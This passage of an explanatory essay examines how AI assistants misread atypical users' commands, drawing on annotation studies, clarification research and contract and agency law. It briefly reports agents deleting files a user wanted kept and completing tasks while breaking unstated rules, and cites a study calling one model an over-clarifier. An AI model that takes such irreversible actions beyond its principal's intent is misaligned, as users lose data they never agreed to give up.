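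People differed even when they seemed to want nearly the same thing, as when one wanted "key papers" in human-computer interaction and another wanted "important papers". *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search*, by the same researchers, reports great variation even among people who described their goal the same way. So some of the gap comes from differences that a fuller description of the goal wouldn't reveal.

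A search engine can partly avoid the problem because it shows a list. A results page for "CHI" can include links for both the investor and the acupuncturist, and each can ignore the rest. An assistant given the drafts command has to leave the folder in one state, so it can't serve both users who mean A and users who mean B.

### Sarcasm and emotions

People have also labelled their own social media posts. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three others that they had written themselves. For each sarcastic tweet, the author had to explain why it was sarcastic and say the same thing without sarcasm. Three other people then read each tweet in a test set, and the majority decided whether it was sarcastic:

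| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they thought were sarcastic weren't. Overall, they agreed with the people who wrote them 83% of the time. A reader who assumed that no tweet was sarcastic would have agreed 81% of the time while misreading every sarcastic one. About a fifth of the tweets were sarcastic, so most of the agreement came from the other four fifths, as it did with the archivists' commands.

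The 45% depends heavily on what share of the collected tweets were sarcastic. If only 5% were sarcastic and readers were equally good at spotting them, 78% of the tweets they took as sarcastic would be sincere. The 30% doesn't depend on that share.

How often a speaker is misread also depends on who the readers are. Oprea and Magdy describe a study by Aditya Joshi and colleagues, who had Indian linguists relabel tweets that Americans had labeled for sarcasm. Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. If a company hires its labelers in one country, people elsewhere are more likely to be atypical speakers for its assistant, even if they are typical in their own country.

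Sarcasm is an extreme case because sarcastic people often say the opposite of what they mean. More recently, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well others identify emotions in 729 posts by 123 American social media users. The users labelled the emotions they had expressed, choosing from 27 emotions or "neutral". The researchers then asked six other people and five language models from 2023 and 2024 to label each post. Three of the people shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the user in at least two of these.

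| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of the emotions named by a person or model that the author had also named. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the person or model found, and F1 combines the two. The figures are averages over the emotions. The models did better than people mainly because they found more of the authors' emotions, not because they guessed right more often.

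Some of the misses are easy to understand. One author wrote, "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove," and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, none of which the words clearly express. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that looked emotional.

The low scores exaggerate how badly people understand each other, because a reader who chooses "joy" gets no credit if the author chose "excitement". Li and colleagues also suspected that some authors had labelled their posts carelessly. And people can misjudge how somebody feels but still do what she asks.

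Readers similar to the author did only slightly better than dissimilar readers, and the models' typical score stayed the same when the researchers gave them the author's age, gender and race. In the drafts example, knowing the group cut the error by a third because the archivists favoured a different reading. If age, gender and race divide speakers less sharply than that, making the labelers demographically representative will help atypical speakers only a little. It may still be worthwhile, since off-the-shelf models seem to lean slightly towards the judgments of some groups.

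### Conversations with language models

Recent studies of language models have produced many third-party labels. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. Two annotators agreed 47.4% of the time. If every user had a definite opinion, at least 26% of the individual judgments must have been wrong, and the real figure could be much higher.

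In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language model rated the same items on a graded scale and matched the people's most common answer 63% of the time when all five agreed, but only 34% when just two did. Designers who use such a model in place of human readers can expect it to be least reliable where readers disagree.

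*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a project that used what software developers typed after an AI's answer to estimate how satisfied they were with it. Annotators didn't judge whether the answers were correct, because that would have required fully understanding what the developer wanted. They chose "Cannot Judge" if they couldn't determine the developer's satisfaction within about three minutes.

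All of these figures come from outsiders, so they measure how much readers disagree, not how many users a system misreads. A better experiment would ask users of an assistant to mark which files they want deleted just before they type the command, then compare those marks with a panel's readings. Asking beforehand is better because, as Grice noted, people who explain afterwards what they meant are sometimes deciding rather than remembering. Each user should also contribute many commands. Otherwise, if the panel misreads 15% of all commands, researchers can't tell whether it misreads 15% of everybody's commands or nearly all the commands of a few people.

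### Can speakers adapt?

A defender of the typical reading can reply that people will learn how the assistant interprets commands and phrase theirs accordingly. Suppose half of the users who mean B or C switch to a clearer command, such as "Delete everything marked draft". The assistant then misreads 15 users in 100 instead of 30. Of the 85 who still type "Delete the old drafts", 82% mean A, so the typical reading of that phrase is correct more often than before.

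People do adjust in this way to search engines. Mehrotra and colleagues treat a reworded query as a sign that the user was dissatisfied with the results, and Chouldechova and Mease suggest that many people who misspell a query soon type it correctly. But users notice bad search results at once and lose only a few seconds, whereas they may not notice for months that a file is gone.

How well people can adapt also depends on why they were atypical. A user with an unusual goal often knows that it is unusual and can explain it. Someone who uses words in a private sense probably doesn't know it, because people overestimate how much others share their concepts. A person writing in a second language may know that her command is unclear but lack the words to improve it. Users can't anticipate their own slips. A user who relies on shared history can easily spell it out once they remember that the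 assistant doesn't have it.

### When a speaker model makes things worse

An assistant does not always do better by thinking harder about its user. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a robot that learns what a person wants by watching her act. A "literal" person does what she wants, while a "pedagogic" person chooses actions that will show the robot what she wants. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching it.

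Let $V$ measure how well a person and a robot do together. Its first subscript stands for the person and its second for the robot, with $P$ for pedagogic and $L$ for literal. Milli and Dragan prove that

$$V_{PP} \ge V_{PL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LP}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best one for a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. Second, a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. Third, the literal robot is the best one for a literal person. The second step restates the argument that speakers will adapt to a simple, known standard, but it assumes this adaptation helps, so it can't be evidence that adapting helps.

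The worst combination is a pedagogic robot with a literal person, because the robot treats the person's actions as lessons when they weren't meant to teach. An assistant could make the same mistake with our user if it counts the fact that she didn't type something clearer as evidence against C. If she typed the first phrase that came to mind, that inference makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

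Milli and Dragan checked the theory against data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people moved around a grid. Three colours of tile could each be safe or cost points. Some participants only earned points for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would get a bonus for the learner's points. The second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them, so people adapt when they know somebody is learning from them and they benefit from that learning.

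As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason seems to be that people varied, since the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those who were supposed to be teaching. In simulations, this much variation reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. Variation doesn't explain the whole result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead.

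Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can predict what people do better than another, yet infer what they want less well. Their example is less troubling than it sounds, because both models in it assume that two goals are equally common, while in the data one is twice as common as the other. The worse predictor has an error that happens to offset this mistake. With the right frequencies, the better predictor also infers the goals better. The warning is still fair, because a designer rarely knows the right frequencies.

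The experiment was about movements on a grid, and even its literal robot reasoned about what a person wanted. It doesn't directly compare a typical reading with a model of one speaker. The drafts example does allow such a comparison. Suppose the assistant guesses whether a user is an archivist, is right with probability $r$ for both groups, and always acts on its guess. Whenever it puts somebody in the wrong group, it misreads her 90% of the time. Its overall error is therefore

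$$0.20\,r + 0.90\,(1-r) = 0.90 - 0.70\,r.$$

This error rate is lower than the 30% from always choosing A only if $r$ is above 6/7, or about 86%. An assistant that guesses right 80% of the time misreads 34% of users, so using its speaker model is worse overall than always choosing A.

It could avoid this by switching to B only when it is more than 60% sure that the user is an archivist, the point above which B is the more likely meaning. This rule never does worse on average than always choosing A if the assistant's probabilities are accurate, but it can if the assistant is overconfident. Some designers would still accept a few more mistakes overall so that no group has nearly all its commands misunderstood. The assistant that is right 80% of the time misreads 50% of the archivists, down from 90%, but 30% of the sales staff, up from 15%.

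## How can an atypical speaker be understood without a model of that speaker's mind?

An assistant doesn't have to guess who the archivists are or what they want, because they can tell it. There are six main ways to let them, and each requires the system to remember a different amount about the user:

| Remedy | What the system keeps about the user | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower reference population | Her group | Choose it once |
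| Definitions stated in advance | Her definitions | Realise which words need one |
| Dictionary learned from corrections | What she has meant by particular phrases | Notice mistakes |
| Paraphrase to confirm | Nothing | Read it every time |
| Several readings shown at once | Nothing | Pick one |
| Clarifying question | Nothing | Answer it |

### Choosing a narrower group

An archivist could select "archive" in a settings menu, and the interpreter would then predict how archivists would understand her commands. In the earlier example, knowing the group cut the share of archivists the assistant misread from 90% to 40%. A menu also avoids the wrong guesses about a speaker that can make an assistant with a speaker model perform worse than one without.

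Courts have long done something similar. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, words have their general meaning unless something indicates a different one, and technical terms have their technical meaning within their field. In one of its examples, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a landlord agrees to pay for a restaurant's electricity and the tenant for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food". Ordinarily, "fuel" would not include electricity, but if the local restaurant trade uses the word to cover electricity for cooking, a court may read the lease that way. However, the parties evidently didn't adopt the trade's usage if the lease also requires a tenant who installs an electric range to add a meter and pay for the range's power. That clause would be pointless if "fuel" already covered electricity.

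An assistant needs the same flexibility, because an archivist sorting her holiday photographs may use "old" like everybody else. Her profession should inform the assistant's guess about what she means without settling it.

This remedy hardly reintroduces a speaker model, since the system stores only one fact, which the user chose to give it. But the designer has to keep the groups from getting too small, because a group like "archivists who keep unmarked versions of their proposals" may have only one member. Requiring at least a hundred members per group would prevent this but leave our user without a group that shares her reading.

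### Defining terms in advance

She could instead write, "By 'old drafts' I mean everything marked as a draft," and the software would attach this sentence to her commands as context. The interpreter wouldn't need to change. It would still predict a typical reader's interpretation, and almost any reader who sees the definition will choose C.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how much agents depend on what their instructions state. They took 48 computer tasks, wrote complete instructions for each, and then made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous, or left them out. Five models ran each version in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools. With three attempts each, that made 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, and much less often without them:

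| What was unclear | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Despite the zero, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks when the constraints were missing, but they nearly always broke a rule that nobody had told them about. The researchers designed the tasks to have such rules, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But our user's wish to keep the unmarked versions is this kind of unstated rule, and her assistant also finished the job while breaking it.

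Definitions take effort to write, and sometimes it is easier to specify the result directly. Wagner and colleagues prove that this happens once a task is specific enough. Let $\sigma$ be the number of bits of information that the user has to get across. Describing the task in ordinary language takes at least $\sigma + \Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a narrow subject. A formal language always specifies one exact outcome. That takes $H + R$ bits, where $H$ is the least that could identify the outcome and $R$ is the formal language's own waste. The formal language is therefore shorter whenever

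$$\sigma > H + R - \Delta.$$

Tick boxes beside the files are a very simple formal language. With four files, ticking two boxes is quicker than writing a definition. With four thousand, nobody would ever want most combinations of ticks, so $R$ is huge and "everything marked as a draft" is much shorter than a list of ticks. The definition can also be reused for the next folder.

The main weakness of definitions is that people don't know which of their words need defining. Marti and colleagues found that even people with rare concepts tend to think most others share them. Wagner and colleagues add that some speakers have no conscious preference until they see a result they dislike, so they can't define their terms in advance.

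A stored definition is a speaker model in the sense used here, because it represents what one person usually means. But it is a very shallow one. The speaker wrote it herself, she can read and delete it, and it doesn't contain her reasons.

### Learning a dictionary from corrections

An assistant could also build up the definitions from its mistakes. After our user complained about the wrong deletions, a personal dictionary could record that she used "old drafts" to mean everything marked as a draft. This keeps her correction, which would be lost if a panel relabeled the command, and avoids retraining the interpreter that everyone shares.

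A game called SHRDLURN is the best demonstration that people can teach a machine their own way of talking. Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, paid 100 people to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks by typing commands. The computer began each game with no knowledge of any language. After each command it showed a ranked list of possible results, and the player scrolled down to the one they meant. Their choice moved the blocks and gave the computer an author label to learn from.

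All 100 players finished the game's 50 tasks, typing 10,223 commands in total. Most used English, one used Polish, and five made up their own languages, which were more precise and consistent than ordinary English. However, 22 players never taught the computer a real language. They typed things like "how are you" and finished by scrolling past an average of 21.6 results per command, compared with 7.4 for everyone else.

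Wang and colleagues measured how often the computer's first guess at a command was right, before it learned from the player's choice. They ranked players by how little they had to scroll:

| Learning method | Top 10 players | Top 50 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember whole commands | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Learn from parts of commands | 48.6% | 44.9% | 33.3% |
| The same, with pragmatic reasoning | 52.8% | 45.8% | 33.8% |

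The first row is a dictionary of complete phrases, which helps only when a player repeats a phrase. Learning what the parts of a command do roughly doubled the accuracy.

The pragmatic method also took into account why the player had chosen these words. In the researchers' illustration, the computer has learned that "remove red" takes away red blocks, and the player then types "remove cyan". Because the two commands share a word, the basic method gives a probability of 0.6 to removing red again and 0.2 to removing cyan. Since a player who wanted red removed would probably have typed "remove red" again, the pragmatic method lowers the first probability to 0.24 and raises the second to 0.38.

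Pragmatic reasoning raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for the ten best players but gave the others almost no benefit. If every player counts equally, the averages in the paper imply that accuracy stayed at about 47% for players ranked 11 to 20 and about 22% for the bottom fifty. Wang and colleagues report that pragmatic reasoning could even hurt the less successful players. It assumes that speakers choose words carefully and consistently, and many of these players didn't. Milli and Dragan found the same problem with robots that assume every human action is meant to teach them.

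A dictionary suits people who use words oddly but consistently. For most speakers, the designer can leave out reasoning about why they chose their words, which is the step closest to modelling their minds.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. SHRDLURN used a simple statistical model that had to learn even the names of colours in about 90 commands, whereas a modern assistant already knows English and has to learn only a user's exceptions. But the game was too easy in another way, because a wrong guess only made the player scroll and never destroyed anything. An assistant that learns from corrections after acting has to make mistakes first, and the user has to notice them.

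A dictionary entry can also be too general. Our user meant C partly because she wanted a record of how this proposal developed. If the dictionary lists C as her general meaning for "old drafts", the assistant may misread her in a folder where she has no such goal. Before saving an entry, the assistant could ask whether she always means this.

### Showing the reading before acting

Checking the interpretation with the user before acting avoids the damage and requires no memory of the user. The assistant might say, "I'll delete versions 1 and 2 of the proposal and keep version 3 and the letter." Our user would say no, even if she didn't know that her use of "old drafts" was unusual. A paraphrase is useful only if it states the consequences. If the assistant said "I'll delete the old drafts," she would approve, and it would delete the wrong files.

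If she says no, the assistant still has to find out what she meant. Suppose it offers paraphrases A, B and C one at a time, in order of popularity. With the 70/20/10 split, users read 1.4 paraphrases on average. Archivists, who mean A only 10% of the time, read 2.2, and our user reads all three. Atypical speakers still have to read more than others, though this is much better than losing files.

Showing the readings together is fairer. The assistant can leave the folder in only one state, but it can first preview all three and let the user choose.

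Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small open model to answer in this way. In one example, a film database receives the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. The model states each reading, up to about five, and gives an answer for each. During training, it earned more reward on an ambiguous request for covering more of the valid answers, and lost reward on a clear request for every extra answer.

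The researchers point out that annotator disagreement naturally provides the several valid answers needed for training. This method therefore depends most on the minority labels that a majority vote would discard.

| Ambiguous requests | Trained small model found every valid answer | Best of the larger, untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 61% | 50% |
| Database requests | 74% | 18% |
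| Database requests from a new collection | 49% | 38% |

The larger models had almost sixty times as many parameters and received only instructions to look for several readings. So size alone doesn't give a model this skill, though these are 2025 models and newer ones may need less training.

The trained model also offered alternatives when a request had only one reading. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of its answers were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are safer than silently choosing the wrong one. That is true for any single command, but a user who gets three options for every simple request will probably start clicking the first one.

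The researchers also had people check whether each stated reading fitted the answer that came with it, and they judged that it did about nine times in ten. For an assistant that deletes files, the remaining tenth is a serious problem because the user might approve one action and get another. A designer can avoid this by generating the preview from the planner's list of deletions instead of the interpreter's interpretation of what the user meant.

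Paraphrases and previews don't require a speaker model, since the system can show the same ones to everybody who types the same command in the same context. But it can preview only readings it has identified. If 10% of readers choose a particular reading, a panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one of those readers, and a panel of 29 has a 95% chance. If only the user would think of her reading, no panel is large enough to find it, so the list of previews needs a "none of these" option.

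### When to ask

Previews take up the user's time, so designers may want the assistant to ask only when it seems worthwhile. A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a question:

$$(1-p)\,L > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, $L$ is the cost of getting it wrong and $c$ is the cost of asking. With a pooled confidence of 0.70, an error cost of 3 and a question cost of 1, the expected cost of a mistake is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$. This is less than 1, so the assistant goes ahead and acts on A.

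But 0.9 is an average over groups with very different expected losses. The assistant misreads 15% of the sales staff, so their expected loss is 0.45. It misreads 90% of the archivists, so theirs is 2.7, nearly three times the loss from being asked a question. Under the rule, the assistant doesn't ask the archivists, even though they most need to be asked.

| Policy | Sales staff | Archivists | Average |
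|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pooled rule and act | 0.45 | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| Ask everybody | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask only users who say they are archivists | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The last policy is clearly the best if archivists are willing to identify themselves. If they aren't, the designer can apply the rule to whichever group the assistant misreads most. Since 2.7 is more than 1, the assistant then asks everybody. Sales staff lose 0.55 each and archivists gain 1.7, while the average loss rises by only 0.1. The designer needs author labels to measure how often the assistant misreads each group, but the assistant doesn't need to know which group the person typing belongs to. The groups can't be too small, because there will nearly always be some tiny group that the assistant misreads badly, and it would then ask about everything.

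The rule also assumes that one answer settles the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version. The agent has a probability $b(\theta)$ for each thing the user might want, and calculates how well it could do now and how well it could expect to do after each possible answer. The difference is the value of the question $q$:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

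Here $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under the current probabilities $b$, $y$ is a possible answer, and $b_y$ denotes the probabilities after that answer. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking it, and otherwise acts.

In the drafts example, a multiple-choice question that lists A, B and C is worth 0.9, because it removes all risk of error. "Should I delete the letter?" is worth 0.6. If the user says no, she means A, but if she says yes, the assistant will choose B and still be wrong a third of the time. "Should I keep version 1?" is worth only 0.3, since most users will say no, which leaves both A and B possible.

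Dong and colleagues tested this method with two models from 2025 on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Whether the method needs a speaker model depends on where $b$ comes from. In the flight task, the agent saw the user's choices from five earlier rounds, so $b$ described that person. A designer who wants to avoid modeling the speaker can use the readers' shares for $b$, but then faces the problem of pooled confidence.

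Current agents ask questions much less systematically than this. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each, on seven office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems a little harsh because every set of instructions had a gap, though some gaps were harmless.

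When the two models did ask, they asked late, on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task. A separate experiment supplied the missing information at fixed points. When the goal was missing, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 without help. It rose to 0.78 if the information arrived 10% of the way through, but only to 0.50 at 30%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. A model told to delete files would need to ask before the first deletion.

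In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents asked questions in only 9% to 11% of the runs with unclear instructions under three of the harnesses, and in 27% under the fourth. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so designers can influence it without retraining the model. The researchers estimated that answering these questions would raise success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only three when the constraints were missing, since agents rarely ask about rules they don't know exist.

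Telling a model to ask more doesn't work well, either. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted this way asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. The model in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a model that matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, partly by choosing questions that users could answer. Fewer and easier questions lower $c$, so asking more people becomes worthwhile.

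*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) offers a better way to judge the questions. It turns each decision into a mathematical problem, so that a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan. A question about a fact that couldn't change the plan earns no credit, even if it sounds sensible to an annotator.

However good these systems become, they will mostly ask when a command looks unclear. If all hundred readers choose A, the assistant's confidence is 1, so under the rule it never asks, even if our user means C every time. A paraphrase would protect her because the assistant shows it whether or not the command looks ambiguous. A record of what she meant last time would also protect her.

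### What courts do when somebody knows

The law has had to decide for a long time when a person's own meaning should override the ordinary one. Section 201 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* makes this depend on what each side knew. For an assistant and its user, it would work roughly like this:

| Situation | Whose meaning counts |
|---|---|
| Both attach the same meaning to the words, however unusual | The shared meaning |
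| They differ, and only the assistant knows or has reason to know it | The user's |
| They differ, and only the user knows or has reason to know it | The assistant's |
| They differ, and neither has reason to know it | Neither's |

Under the rule in the first row, two parties can prove that they agreed to use "five hundred feet" to mean one hundred inches, which Holmes would not have allowed. In one of the Restatement's examples, a builder is to be paid by the square yard of concrete surface on a bridge deck. Both sides had worked from estimates that counted only the top, so the builder is paid only for the top. Open Casebook also reproduces a comment that the preference for general usage is "not a rule excluding contrary evidence". Courts in many US states will consider less outside evidence than the Restatement allows.

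The second row describes our user after her first complaint. The assistant now knows what she means by "old drafts", and she has no reason to expect it to ignore that. If it deletes versions 1 and 2 again, it can't defend itself by pointing out that seventy readers in a hundred would have done the same. The third row partly supports the typical reading. A user who knows that her assistant follows ordinary usage and that her own usage is odd should explain herself. But most atypical speakers don't know that their usage is odd, so they fall into the fourth row, where a court may find that there was never an agreement. The equivalent for an assistant is to leave the files alone until it has asked.

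Courts have also accepted a writer's private use of a word in wills, when nobody can ask what the writer meant. In the English case *Thorn v Dickens* (1906), a man's entire will read "all for mother". The court gave his estate to his wife because he used to call her "mother".

The closest legal relationship to the one between a user and an assistant is agency, in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority to act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that she wants him to act. Section 2.02 extends this to steps that are necessary or incidental to her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of someone who asks another person to repair her brakes. Presumably he may pick up a socket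 wrench without separate permission, but he may not open a research laboratory to develop a new kind of brake.

An agent who knows that his principal uses "old drafts" in her own way can't reasonably believe that she means what the phrase ordinarily means. His authority also ends if circumstances change so much that he should realise she would no longer agree. These rules require him to have beliefs about what she wants, which is more than a typical-reader system requires. But those beliefs must be based on what she has communicated, so he can't act on his own theory about what would be good for her.

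A designer who wants to avoid modelling the speaker's mind can follow the rule about known meanings fairly easily. The assistant acts on the typical reading unless the user has told it, in a definition or a correction, that she means something else. The phrase "reason to know" is harder to apply. Suppose our user emailed a colleague last week to say that she always keeps the unmarked versions of her proposals. A human secretary who had read the email would have had reason to know what she meant. An assistant that never reads her email would not. If it searched her email for clues, it would be building the speaker model that the designer wanted to avoid.
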